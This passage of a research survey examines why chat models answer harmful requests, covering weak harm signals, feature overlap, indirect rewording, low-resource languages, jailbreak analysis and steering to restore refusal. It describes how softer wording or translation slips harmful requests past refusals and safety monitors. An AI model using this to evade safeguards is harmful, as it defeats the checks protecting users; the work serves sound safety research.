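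If overlaps with harm are positive as often as negative, interference should cause needless refusals as well as missed harm, because it will raise the harm reading for some harmless requests. Models do refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, but those words are related to harm. Needless refusals caused by features unrelated to harm would be better evidence of interference. If the argument about opposite directions is right, there should be fewer of these refusals, because the large overlaps would be mostly negative.

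A feature that lowers the harm reading does not always distort it. If a request comes with details that make a legitimate purpose likely, the model may have learned to treat those details as evidence against harm. For example, the feature for a fire investigator's report could lower the reading for this reason, and it would do so even in a model with enough room to represent every feature without overlap. To blame superposition, a researcher would have to show that the feature lowers the reading even though it is not evidence about whether the request is harmful.

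Interference between features explains one measurement described earlier better than a weak harmful meaning does. Chua and colleagues found that, for one kind of adversarial prompt, the average harm reading in Llama-3.1-8B was negative and lower than for benign requests. A weak harmful meaning should still raise the reading slightly above the benign level, but a strong feature with a negative overlap can push it below. Wording that the model has learned to associate with safe requests can also lower the reading this way, and the average for a group of prompts does not show which of the two caused it.

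## How strong the harm signal is when a model answers a harmful request

Measuring the harm signal in requests the model answers can help distinguish two explanations for why it didn't refuse. If the harmful meaning was too weak to trigger refusal, the signal should be weaker in answered requests than in refused ones. If the model registered the harm but didn't refuse, the signal should be about as strong in both. A weak signal is therefore evidence against the second explanation, but it doesn't show what weakened the signal. Interference from overlapping features is one possible cause.

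### One request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the harm signal in Gemma-4-31B, an open chat model from Google. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each phrased indirectly, directly and bluntly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the missing versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote those that Opus 5 refused to write. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked that the intent had not changed, so Opus 5 was mostly checking its own work. Two people also reviewed 100 of the requests. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of cases, and the other in 100%. They usually recognised the indirect version as the least explicit, but often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The comparison between the indirect version and the other two is therefore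 the most reliable.

Karne drew eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. The softer versions could have been milder requests that deserved an answer, so two automatic graders compared each answer with the original request. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests. Two people rated a sample of 200 answers and called nearly all of them harmful. Qwen3-32B also answered far more of the indirect versions, but Karne took internal readings only from Gemma.

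The harm reading comes from the last token of the request, along the direction that Latent Guard uses. The refusal reading comes from the last token of the chat template. Both readings are measured in standard deviations of the readings for 10,000 ordinary prompts, so a typical harmless prompt has a reading of about 0. The refused group in the table includes requests that got only evasive replies.

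| Version | Outcome | Requests | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | +1.22 | +2.51 |
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | +3.06 | +6.27 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | +1.54 | +3.09 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | +3.86 | +7.49 |
| Blunt | Answered | 12 | +1.52 | +2.89 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | +4.90 | +8.26 |

The answered and refused groups contain different requests, so severity could explain part of the gap between them. Comparing two versions of the same request avoids this problem. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the harm reading averaged 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version.

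### How well a threshold fits

On average, the harm signal is stronger for answered harmful requests than for harmless prompts, and much weaker than for refused requests, as the two-threshold model predicts. The two-threshold model also requires individual answered requests to have intermediate signals, but an average of +1.22 could instead come from a mixture of requests with signals like those of refused requests and requests with signals like those of harmless prompts.

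Karne's figures allow a rough check. For the indirect versions, about 40% of the answered requests would need readings like those of refused requests to produce that average. About 16% of the answered requests would then have readings above +3.44, and about 40% would have readings above +1.09. The actual shares are 8% and 50%, so there are more intermediate readings than such a mixture would produce.

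The threshold is not sharp, however. Among the indirect versions, 14% of the refused requests had harm readings below +1.09, and 24% of the answered ones had readings above +2.11. A cutoff at +2.11 on the harm reading would correctly sort 71% of these requests into answered and refused, compared with 83% for a cutoff at +3.44 on the refusal reading. Something besides this harm reading therefore influences whether the model answers.

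The same figures show little sign of a broken link between the harm and refusal signals. If the refusal signal is $r = \gamma s + \beta$, a broken link would mean a smaller $\gamma$ or a negative $\beta$, so answered requests would have an unusually low refusal reading for their harm reading. But in the indirect versions, the average refusal reading is 2.06 times the average harm reading for answered requests and 2.05 times for refused ones. This evidence is limited because the two readings may largely measure the same thing. Karne built both directions by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, at nearby tokens and in partly overlapping layers.

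A low harm reading could also result from the model's decision to answer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* warns that the reading can partly reflect the model's plan to refuse. If it does, a request the model is about to answer will get a lower reading even when the model represents it as equally harmful. Karne reduces this risk by taking the reading at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect harmfulness. Some risk remains because the model may start forming its plan while it processes the request.

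### Why the low readings do not demonstrate superposition

A weak harmful meaning could produce all of these readings even if its direction were perpendicular to every other feature in the model. A researcher would at least have to find features that are stronger in the indirect versions and overlap negatively with harm before attributing the drop to superposition. Karne changed the text, which changes many features at once, and did not measure their overlaps.

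The measurements also do not show that the activations represent a harmless meaning alongside the harmful one. These requests do not depend on a word with two meanings, and a harmful aim can be less prominent in an activation even when no other meaning competes with it.

The harm direction may also partly measure explicit wording. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier from Alibaba that labels requests safe or unsafe. For half of the requests, Karne computed the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne then added this change to the guard's activations for the indirect versions in the other half, leaving their text unchanged, and the guard flagged more of them. The test covered requests that Gemma had answered, of which the guard initially flagged 26%.

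| Direction added to the guard's activations | Flagged after half a step | Flagged after a full step |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, from harmful requests | 91% | 100% |
| The same, without its harm component | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 28% | 26% |

A full step is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions. The direction from harmless requests worked nearly as well as the one from harmful requests. It also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for the harmful-request direction. So explicit wording raises the guard's harm reading even if nothing harmful is present.

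If Gemma represents harm in a similar way, part of the drop in its readings reflects softer wording and is little evidence that the harmful meaning is weaker. The directions for explicitness and harm overlap in the guard, but this may be only because blunt wording and harmful content occur together in the training data, not because the guard has too few dimensions.

### Whether keywords and explicitness differ

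*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful prompts whether or not they contained trigger words, and the average harm-probe score was 0.98 in both cases. The harm signal in this model therefore does not seem to depend on alarming vocabulary, which appears to conflict with the results for Gemma.

Two differences reduce the conflict. A prompt without trigger words can still state a harmful aim plainly in ordinary vocabulary. And if a model already refuses every request, trigger words cannot raise its refusal rate, so a small effect could not have shown up.

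Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided that ceiling. They took 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time, and 39% on average, and inserted a single harm word unrelated to the request. They kept the cases in which the same model, in a fresh chat, could identify the word that did not belong. In those cases, refusal rose by 31 percentage points when the word came at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. On 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered, a harm word at the end raised refusal by 10 to 49 points.

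To find out what such a word does inside a model, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each a harm word and a neutral word of the same length. They subtracted the activation for the neutral word from that for the harm word, which cancels the effects of the prompt and of adding any word. Just before the reply, the remaining difference was similar for most of the harm words. For 21 of the 24, the cosine between the word's own average direction and the shared direction was 0.82 to 0.96. Adding the shared direction to unedited prompts raised refusal in all eight models by 4 to 39 points, whereas random directions of the same size changed it by at most 2 points.

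Keywords therefore affect refusal, at least in models that don't already refuse everything, though they may work partly through meaning. When Zhang and colleagues added the ten words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts, refusal rose by 37 points, and nearly all of those refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. In those cases, the model was responding to what it read as a different request, rather than just reacting to an alarming word.

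Grammar can itself affect whether a model refuses. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the two sentence forms with the highest refusal rates for harmful requests, 98% and 100%, also had the highest rates of needless refusal, 25% and 30%. This pattern is consistent with a lower threshold for refusal, which would raise both rates.

Probes have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for harmful input wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary. It concludes that probes mainly learn trigger words and the typical form of instructions. Keywords, grammar and explicitness can each change refusal or the measured harm signal without a matching change in how harmful the request is. A low reading on an indirect request is therefore good evidence that the signal available to refusal was weak, but poorer evidence that the model failed to understand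 what the user wanted.

### Training a guard to look past wording

Further training taught a guard to recognise the indirect requests, so the information needed to do so was available. Before that training, all seven safeguards that Karne tested tended to miss the indirect requests that Gemma answered. When set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, each was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch an indirect request that Gemma refused as one that it answered. The ratio was 3.2 for the two probes on Gemma's own activations and 2.8 for Latent Guard. Combining two safeguards barely helped at the same false-alarm rate, because they tended to miss the same requests.

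Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered the indirect version of 105 of those 197. After each round of training, Karne reset the cutoff so that the guard again flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with a harm word flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
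| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When trained only on harmful requests, in all three versions, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same levels of explicitness largely removed that shortcut, because the wording no longer predicted the label. After training on this mixture, the guard also caught an average of 55% of harmful prompts on 24 benchmarks not used in its training, up from 44%.

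Training shrank the gap in the guard's internal harm reading between the indirect requests Gemma refused and those it answered from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. It therefore changed the guard's internal reading as well as its final label. But this improved a separate guard, and the result does not show that the same data would repair Gemma's own refusal.

### The same request in other languages

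Translating a request changes all its words but keeps its meaning, so it also tests the strength of the harm signal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the ten languages with the most web text to 43.9% in the six with the least, while refusal of harmless requests in those six stayed at 9.8%.

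Aziz and colleagues built a harm direction from the ten highest-resource languages and used it to score requests in other languages. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. They conclude that the models mostly represent the harm but fail to act on it.

A harm signal can separate harmful requests from harmless ones well and still be too weak to trigger a refusal. Suppose that in English the signal averages 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses when the signal is above 2. It would refuse 84% of harmful requests. If another language lowers every reading by 1.5, a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one 98% of the time, as in English, but the model refuses only 31% of harmful requests.

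The data show such a shift, with harmful requests getting a lower average harm reading in the lowest-resource languages in all three models. Choosing a new cutoff from only one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often made the reading a better classifier. The study's title therefore overstates the contrast. However, Aziz and colleagues read harm at the last token of the prompt, where the model's plan to refuse may already contribute to the reading.

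Kompella and Mahajan also conclude that failure to recognize harm is not the problem. They compared Sarvam-30B's harm direction in English with its harm directions in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, near the middle of the network, the cosine between the English direction and the others was 0.90, so the model represents harm in nearly the same way across these languages. But the signal is weaker outside English. Before being scaled to length one, the harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages. The signal was also weaker for requests Sarvam answered than for those it refused, by at most 0.95 standard deviations. This is close to the gap of roughly 1.1 inferred from Karne's figures for indirect requests in Gemma.

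The African languages in Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, look very different. The study covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with harmful questions in literal translations and in versions that native speakers adapted to local culture. It measures how much of the English refusal direction $r_{\text{en}}$ is present in the corresponding direction $r_\ell$ for another language:

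$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top}r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

At layer 16 in versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, this share was below 10% for every model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Several shares were negative. The same formula gives about 53 to 60% for the harm directions in Sarvam.

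The formula also shows why a low share need not mean a weak signal. For the literal translations, the directions in the African languages were 28 to 60% as long as the English ones, and the rest of the loss came from the angle between them. Harmful and safe prompts still differed in these languages, but mostly along a direction other than the English one. That difference could be harm in a different form, or a difference in topic.

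Oppong and colleagues also report similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between literal and culturally adapted prompts in the same language. These similarities don't measure how closely either kind of prompt resembles English, so they don't show that the models understood the requests.

Oppong and colleagues' results partly contradict those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 and Llama. If harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones along a direction, the share along that direction should normally be positive, but Oppong and colleagues found it slightly negative for Amharic in both models. The two studies used different prompts, layers and reference languages, any of which could explain the disagreement. The results of Aziz and colleagues deserve more weight on this point because the team first checked that its direction influences refusal, and also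 measured how often the models refused.

Oppong and colleagues estimated the probability that a reply would open with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. They did not measure how often the models gave harmful answers. The estimate excludes refusals with other wording, and it would also be low for a model that cannot write the language properly. Native speakers noted repetition, sudden changes of language and corrupted script in the outputs. They also found a fluent Swahili reply from Mistral that complied with a harmful request, so poor comprehension can't explain every case.

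A serious problem for this kind of evidence in general is that the model may not understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could summarise the goal of a harmful request in English. They recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests but only 10.0 to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. Harmful responses were about as common in those languages as in English when the models had understood the request, and less common when they had not. A weak harm signal on a request that the model cannot understand is poor evidence of how strong the signal is when the model understands a request well enough to answer it.

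### Restoring refusal by adding the harm signal

If the model fails to refuse because the harm signal is weak, strengthening the signal should restore refusal. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction to Sarvam at layer 10, at every step of the reply, for requests in the five Indian languages. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the benign ones it had answered. Adding a random direction of the same size restored refusal for about 13% of the harmful requests.

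In a separate sweep across layers, recovery fell from 93% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan take the drop past layers 11 to 12 as a sign that the model's decision is fixed there, but a direction added at a later layer also has fewer layers left in which to take effect.

This recovery is weaker evidence for the weak-meaning view than it appears, because the same dose would often repair a broken link. Take a refusal threshold of 0.8 and a dose of 0.25:

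| Reason for the failure | Harm reading | Refusal signal before | Refusal signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak meaning | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Link at 70% strength | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Other features contribute −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The model refuses in all three cases after the dose, so a recovery has to be interpreted together with the harm reading from before the dose. That reading distinguishes the weak meaning from the other two cases, but not a weakened link from an opposing contribution by other features, since both start at 0.9.

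Refusal in Sarvam could also be restored without strengthening the harm signal. Attention in the model's last layer pushes against refusal, and halving that contribution made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered. The change caused it to refuse only one of 35 benign prompts and only slightly reduced its ability to predict ordinary text. The weaker harm signal outside English and the last layer's attention may both contribute to Sarvam's failures to refuse.

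Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence on the dose, meaning how much the harm direction is strengthened. Refusal peaked at a larger dose in the lowest-resource languages than in the highest-resource ones. The weak-meaning view predicts this, since the lowest-resource languages also had lower harm readings. But these results are averages over languages, so they do not show whether each request needed a dose equal to the shortfall in its own harm reading.

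They also built a safeguard that decides when to add the direction. A small classifier measures each prompt along ten harm directions, with a cutoff adjusted using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If it classifies the prompt as harmful, the system adds the harm direction. Otherwise, it removes that direction, which is meant to prevent needless refusals. The amount added is large enough to move weak readings toward the range of harmful requests in the highest-resource languages. The table shows averages over the six lowest-resource languages.

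| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after | Not refused despite the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 91% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 48% | 26% |

Across the three models, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed, as expected if a weak signal were the whole problem. Qwen and Llama still did not refuse about a quarter of all harmful requests, even though the system had strengthened the harm signal for them. A weak signal along this one direction cannot fully explain these failures. Either the signal's link to refusal is also weak, or a single direction captures too little of what refusal depends on.

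*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* added the English refusal direction, not a harm direction, to Qwen2.5-14B. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Scores for how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Of the three languages tested with the added direction, it worked best in Belarusian, where the model already separated harmful from harmless prompts most cleanly. The starting rates for Bashkir and Tajik may overstate the danger, because they count every reply that is not a refusal, including useless ones.

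### Which signals are weak and which are intact

The clearest examples of an intact harm signal come from other kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues, and Chua and colleagues, found that with some kinds of adversarial prompt, the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal weakened. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal while leaving the harm signal readable.

The kind of failure researchers see can depend on where in the model they measure the harm signal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, the signal at the last template token weakened along with refusal. Across the 15 fine-tuned versions of each model, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful answers and the signal left at that token ranged from −0.69 to −0.93. A researcher who measured only at that token would have concluded that the signal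 was weak, although harm was still readable in the model.

| Case | Harm signal when the model answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests in Gemma-4-31B | Weak | Answered requests average 40% of the reading of refused ones |
| Worst-supplied languages in Gemma-2-9B | Weak | Readings are lower, and adding the direction nearly always restores refusal |
| The same languages in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Weak, with a further fault | Adding the direction often fails |
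| Indian languages in Sarvam-30B | Weaker than in English, but usable | The direction is shared and shorter, and adding it often restores refusal |
| Some adversarial prompts | Intact | The harm reading stays high while the refusal reading falls |
| Models fine-tuned on harmless data | Intact before the last template token | Harm stays readable while refusal weakens |
| Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in the study by Oppong and colleagues | Cannot say | The English direction may miss the signal, and nobody counted harmful answers |
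| Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B | Cannot say | The model may not understand the requests |
| Prompts with and without trigger words in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cannot say | The model refused all of them |

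## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

When a middle layer gives a low harm reading, the harmful meaning may be weak, it may form only in later layers, or an overlapping feature may be masking it. Studies rarely separate these explanations because most record only one or two quantities, on prompts that differ in several ways at once. Five experiments on the same model and the same requests could separate them better. Researchers have already done parts of three. Of the other two, moving a late meaning into an earlier layer is an established test for factual questions but has only been proposed for refusal, and training small models with different amounts of crowding has only been proposed.

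### A model that refuses to discuss fishing

None of the experiments needs harmful content. A researcher could fine-tune an open chat model to refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as fishing, and answer everything else. This setup is also a proposal. Fishing suits it because the topic shares many words with other subjects. "Bass" can mean a fish or a guitar, and "fly", "pike", "reel" and "tackle" are also ambiguous. If the model is asked "Which bass would suit a beginner?", its reply shows whether it used the forbidden fishing meaning or the permitted musical one. The training examples should leave out these ambiguous words so that the model doesn't learn a rule for them.

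A fishing reading then replaces the harm reading. It measures how far an activation lies along the direction that separates questions about fishing from other questions. If the model refuses every fishing question and nothing else, that direction mixes topic with refusal, which is the problem Arditi and colleagues had. A twin model trained on the same questions but with ordinary answers would help, because its fishing direction cannot contain a refusal to discuss fishing. The researcher would still have to check that the direction works in the refusing model, for example on sentences that mention fishing but give no reason to refuse.

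The main advantage of such a model is that researchers can build each fault into it on purpose:

- **Weak meaning.** Training the model to answer questions that only half concern fishing should raise the refusal threshold.
- **Early check.** If training changes only layers 1 to 14, nothing it adds can read a meaning that forms at layer 20.
- **Broken link.** Training the model to answer fishing questions in one format, such as a quiz, should teach it not to act on what it recognises.
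- **Overlap.** An extra term in the training loss could push the fishing direction to a cosine of −0.3 with an unrelated feature.

A second team would then run the experiments without knowing which model has which fault. If that team can't identify the planted faults, there is little reason to trust its verdict on a real model.

Training on a few thousand examples about fishing is a poor imitation of a commercial model's safety training, so when an experiment works on the fishing model, researchers need to repeat it on real refusals. In those tests, they can limit themselves to changes that push the model toward refusing.

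### Strengthening the second meaning in small steps

The researcher puts ten short sentences about a friend before the question about the bass. In the first of eleven versions, all ten sentences are about music. Each later version replaces one more of them with a sentence about fishing, until all ten are about fishing. For each version, the researcher records what the reply is about, the fishing reading at every layer, and whether the model refuses.

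Under all four explanations, the model can give fishing advice in a middle range, but each predicts different readings there. If the meaning is weak, the reading stays below the threshold at every layer. If the check runs too early, the reading is below the threshold at the check and rises above it some layers later. If the link is broken, the reading is already above the threshold at the check. If features overlap, the plain reading is low, but a reader corrected for the overlapping feature gives a high one. A parallel series that moves between two permitted meanings, such as a bass guitar and a bass voice, serves as the control and should produce no refusals.

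Karne did part of this with three levels of explicitness. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused in the direct wording but answered in the indirect one, the harm reading was 2.4 standard deviations lower in the indirect version. Three levels are too few to show whether the reading for a single request falls gradually or all at once, and rewording by itself also changed the reading.

A second version of the experiment leaves the text alone. The researcher takes the vector for "bass" from a music prompt and from a fishing prompt, mixes them, and patches the mixture into a prompt with no context:

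$$h_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{music}} + \lambda\,h_{\text{fish}}$$

Here $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Mixing two vectors of equal length gives a shorter vector, by 13% at the midpoint if their cosine is 0.5, so the researcher should rescale each mixture to the original length. This version also gives a second test of the early check. A mixture patched in at layer 6 is present before a check at layer 14. If the model gave fishing answers without refusing over some range of $\lambda$ because the meaning formed after the check, that range should disappear.

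Context can also make a model more willing to refuse anything. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates this from better recognition with the same sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ that Gupta and Tanwisuth used. If a model refuses 20 out of 20 requests, the rate of 100% has no finite position on the normal curve. The usual correction adds half a refusal and one request, which makes the rate 20.5/21, or 98%. The study also runs a check that does not depend on the signal-detection model:

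$$\log\frac{a+0.5}{b+0.5}$$

Here $a$ is the number of requests that the model answered before the change and refused after it, and $b$ is the number that it refused before and answered after. In the fishing experiment, a positive value for permitted questions would mean that the added context causes needless refusals.

The readings can mislead. A probe may detect fishing from information that doesn't affect refusal, so its direction should first pass a causal test on plain questions. The choice of token also matters. Reblitz-Richardson found that at the token that determines how the model replies, the activations of four chat models vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. In OLMo-3, moral directions that should have clearly overlapped a three-dimensional moral subspace had 0.40 to 0.47 of their length in it, while random directions matched to the activations reached 0.56. A method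 that scores known moral directions below random ones can't show that moral content is absent. The experiment should therefore measure fishing at tokens of the question, where the activations vary more freely, as well as at the end of the prompt.

### Removing what is left of the harmless meaning

In this experiment the researcher takes a question that got fishing advice and lowers the music meaning to the level it has in a plain fishing question. Let $\hat v$ be the music direction and $h_0$ the activation from the plain question:

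$$h' = h - \hat v\hat v^{\top}h + \hat v\hat v^{\top}h_0$$

If the fishing meaning is weak and the two directions are perpendicular, the fishing reading does not change and refusal does not return. Refusal also does not return if the safeguard checks too early, because the fishing meaning still arrives after the check. If the two directions overlap, the fishing reading rises and refusal returns. If the link from the fishing meaning to refusal is broken, refusal returns only if the music meaning was directly opposing refusal, and in that case the fishing reading was already high.

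Removing a direction also disturbs the directions that overlap with it. Let $a$ be the strength of music, $b$ the strength of fishing, and $c$ the cosine between their directions. The fishing reading starts at $b + ac$. Ablating everything along the music direction leaves

$$b\,(1-c^2)$$

because part of the fishing feature lies along the music direction and disappears with it. At a cosine of −0.3 the loss is 9%, but at 0.7 it is 49%, enough to prevent a refusal that should have returned. The remedy is to estimate $a$ with a corrected reader and subtract only $a\hat v$. That works when the overlap is mild, and fails in the cases where Ahnouch and Elaachak found that a correction is too noisy or impossible.

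Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, developed the closest existing method, called LOCA. It starts from a harmful request that a model refused and an adversarial version that the model answered. It then looks for the fewest changes to the second run that bring refusal back. LOCA first matches the tokens of the two prompts. For every token and every sparse-autoencoder feature $v$, it estimates the effect of copying that feature's strength from the refused run:

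$$\left(\nabla_h D\right)^{\top}v\;\cdot\;(h_0-h)^{\top}v$$

$D$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the first word of the reply are from those in the refused run. The first factor is how sensitive $D$ is to the feature, and the second is how much the feature differs between the runs. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction in $D$, recomputes everything, and repeats this up to 20 times.

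In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes were enough on average. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine in its later layers, Qwen3-8B about ten and Gemma-2-2B about twelve. Two older methods, one of them from Yeo and colleagues, mostly failed even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change in advance, while LOCA does neither. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt the older methods to this task, but the comparison is believable because LOCA also did much worse without these two improvements.

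One LOCA case resembles the proposed experiment. At layer 11 of Llama, LOCA restored refusal by raising a feature for harmful requests and then lowering a feature for harmless requests to write code. A leftover harmless meaning therefore seems to have helped the adversarial prompt succeed. But because the harmful feature had already been raised, we can't tell from this case what the harmless feature did alone. A proper version of the experiment would lower the harmless feature without changing the harm features.

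LOCA has other limits that a new experiment would share:

- It judges refusal by the first word. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the refused and the answered reply began with the same word, and a reply can open like a refusal and then comply. Kumar and Ahuja did grade full replies for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA still did best.
- A sparse autoencoder may not contain the feature that matters, or may give it a misleading label. At layer 3, the last of five changes that restored refusal raised a feature that seemed to stand for harmless questions, which makes no sense under either label.
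- In the middle layers, LOCA increasingly chose tokens from the chat template. By then those tokens may already hold the decision to refuse, and copying a decision is not the same as removing its cause.

A change that restores refusal may also make the model refuse benign requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) controls for this, starting from 400 harmful answers that eight open models actually gave. For each request that drew a harmful answer, it generates 19 harmful rewordings, five benign requests with the same structure, and five benign requests that reuse the alarming words. It scores separately how many of the harmful requests the repaired model refuses and how many of the benign ones it still answers. Four steering methods barely changed scores on a broad knowledge test, but they could sharply reduce the number of benign requests the model answered. For the fishing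 model, the benign requests would be questions about choosing a guitar for a beginner and about tackling in football.

### Moving a late meaning into an earlier layer

Back-patching, the method that Biran and colleagues used on two-step questions, tests timing directly. The researcher runs the prompt once, takes the vector for "bass" from a layer where its fishing reading is high, such as layer 20, and inserts it at layer 10 in a second run. Only the early-check view predicts that refusal returns, and it should stop returning once the vector is inserted above the check. The other explanations don't predict this because a weak meaning stays weak after the move, a broken link already failed to trigger refusal despite a strong signal, and an overlapping feature usually moves along with the meaning it masks.

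A vector from layer 20 may be unreadable at layer 10, so the experiment needs a positive control. The researcher also moves a vector from layer 20 to layer 10 for a question that is plainly about fishing. If that doesn't produce a refusal, the researcher can't conclude anything from a failure with the ambiguous question. A vector from a music question is the negative control. All three vectors need rescaling because activations grow with depth.

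*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) provides a template for such experiments, using harmless ambiguous words. Its prompts include "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", followed by a question about what kind of bank it is. Surrounding the clue with up to five unrelated sentences sharply reduces accuracy. The paper proposes that this happens because of a race, in which information from the clue must reach the word "bank" before the question tokens draw on that word in the middle layers. If it arrives too late, the model answers incorrectly.

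To find when the race ends, Lepori and colleagues stopped tokens from attending to the unrelated sentences, five layers at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy in the early layers and made no difference after about the halfway point. Around the same depth, near layer 20 of 42, the model's eventual answer became readable at the last token. Researchers could apply the same procedure to refusal by hiding the music sentences from the later tokens, a few layers at a time, and finding the last block of layers where this still brings refusal back. That would give an estimate of where the check ends without moving any vector out of its usual layer.

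Back-patching results can be fragile. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) tried 78 pairs of layers on two-step questions and retested the best two. Its control inserted a vector from a question with a different answer.

| Run | Layer 16 to 13, real vector | Control | Layer 19 to 10, real vector | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 210 questions | 36.7% | 29.0% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
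| Second, 420 questions | 38.8% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 31.2% |

The better pair changed from one run to the next, and the paper concludes that effects of this size are not reliable. That may be slightly too harsh, because the move from layer 16 to 13 beat its control every time, while the move from layer 19 to 10 did not. In a third run, the move from 16 to 13 was ahead by 7.6 points on the original questions and 8.6 on fresh ones. Still, anyone who had looked only at the second run would have picked the wrong layers. An experiment needs roughly 550 questions per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gain over a control of 30%, and the layers have to be chosen using a separate set of questions.

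Patched runs can also behave like neither of their sources. In *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's states into its base version moved one score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. The same study found that patching only two layers can miss an effect in other layers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched models that handle images and text, and found that repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy in nearly every case. It attributes the drop to activations drifting further from those the model normally produces.

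The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson scored how differently Llama-3.1-8B responds to added and to removed harmful content. At layer 16, where the model's refusal was already determined, the score was +0.82, which looked like a special property of Llama. At layer 12 the score was −0.28, which was not clearly different from zero.

### Strengthening the topic reading alone

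Here the researcher adds the fishing direction in small doses and records the smallest dose that brings refusal back, separately for each question. With the refusal signal $r = \gamma s + \beta$, where $s$ is the reading, $\gamma$ the strength of the link and $\beta$ the contribution of everything else, that dose is

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\theta-\beta}{\gamma} - s$$

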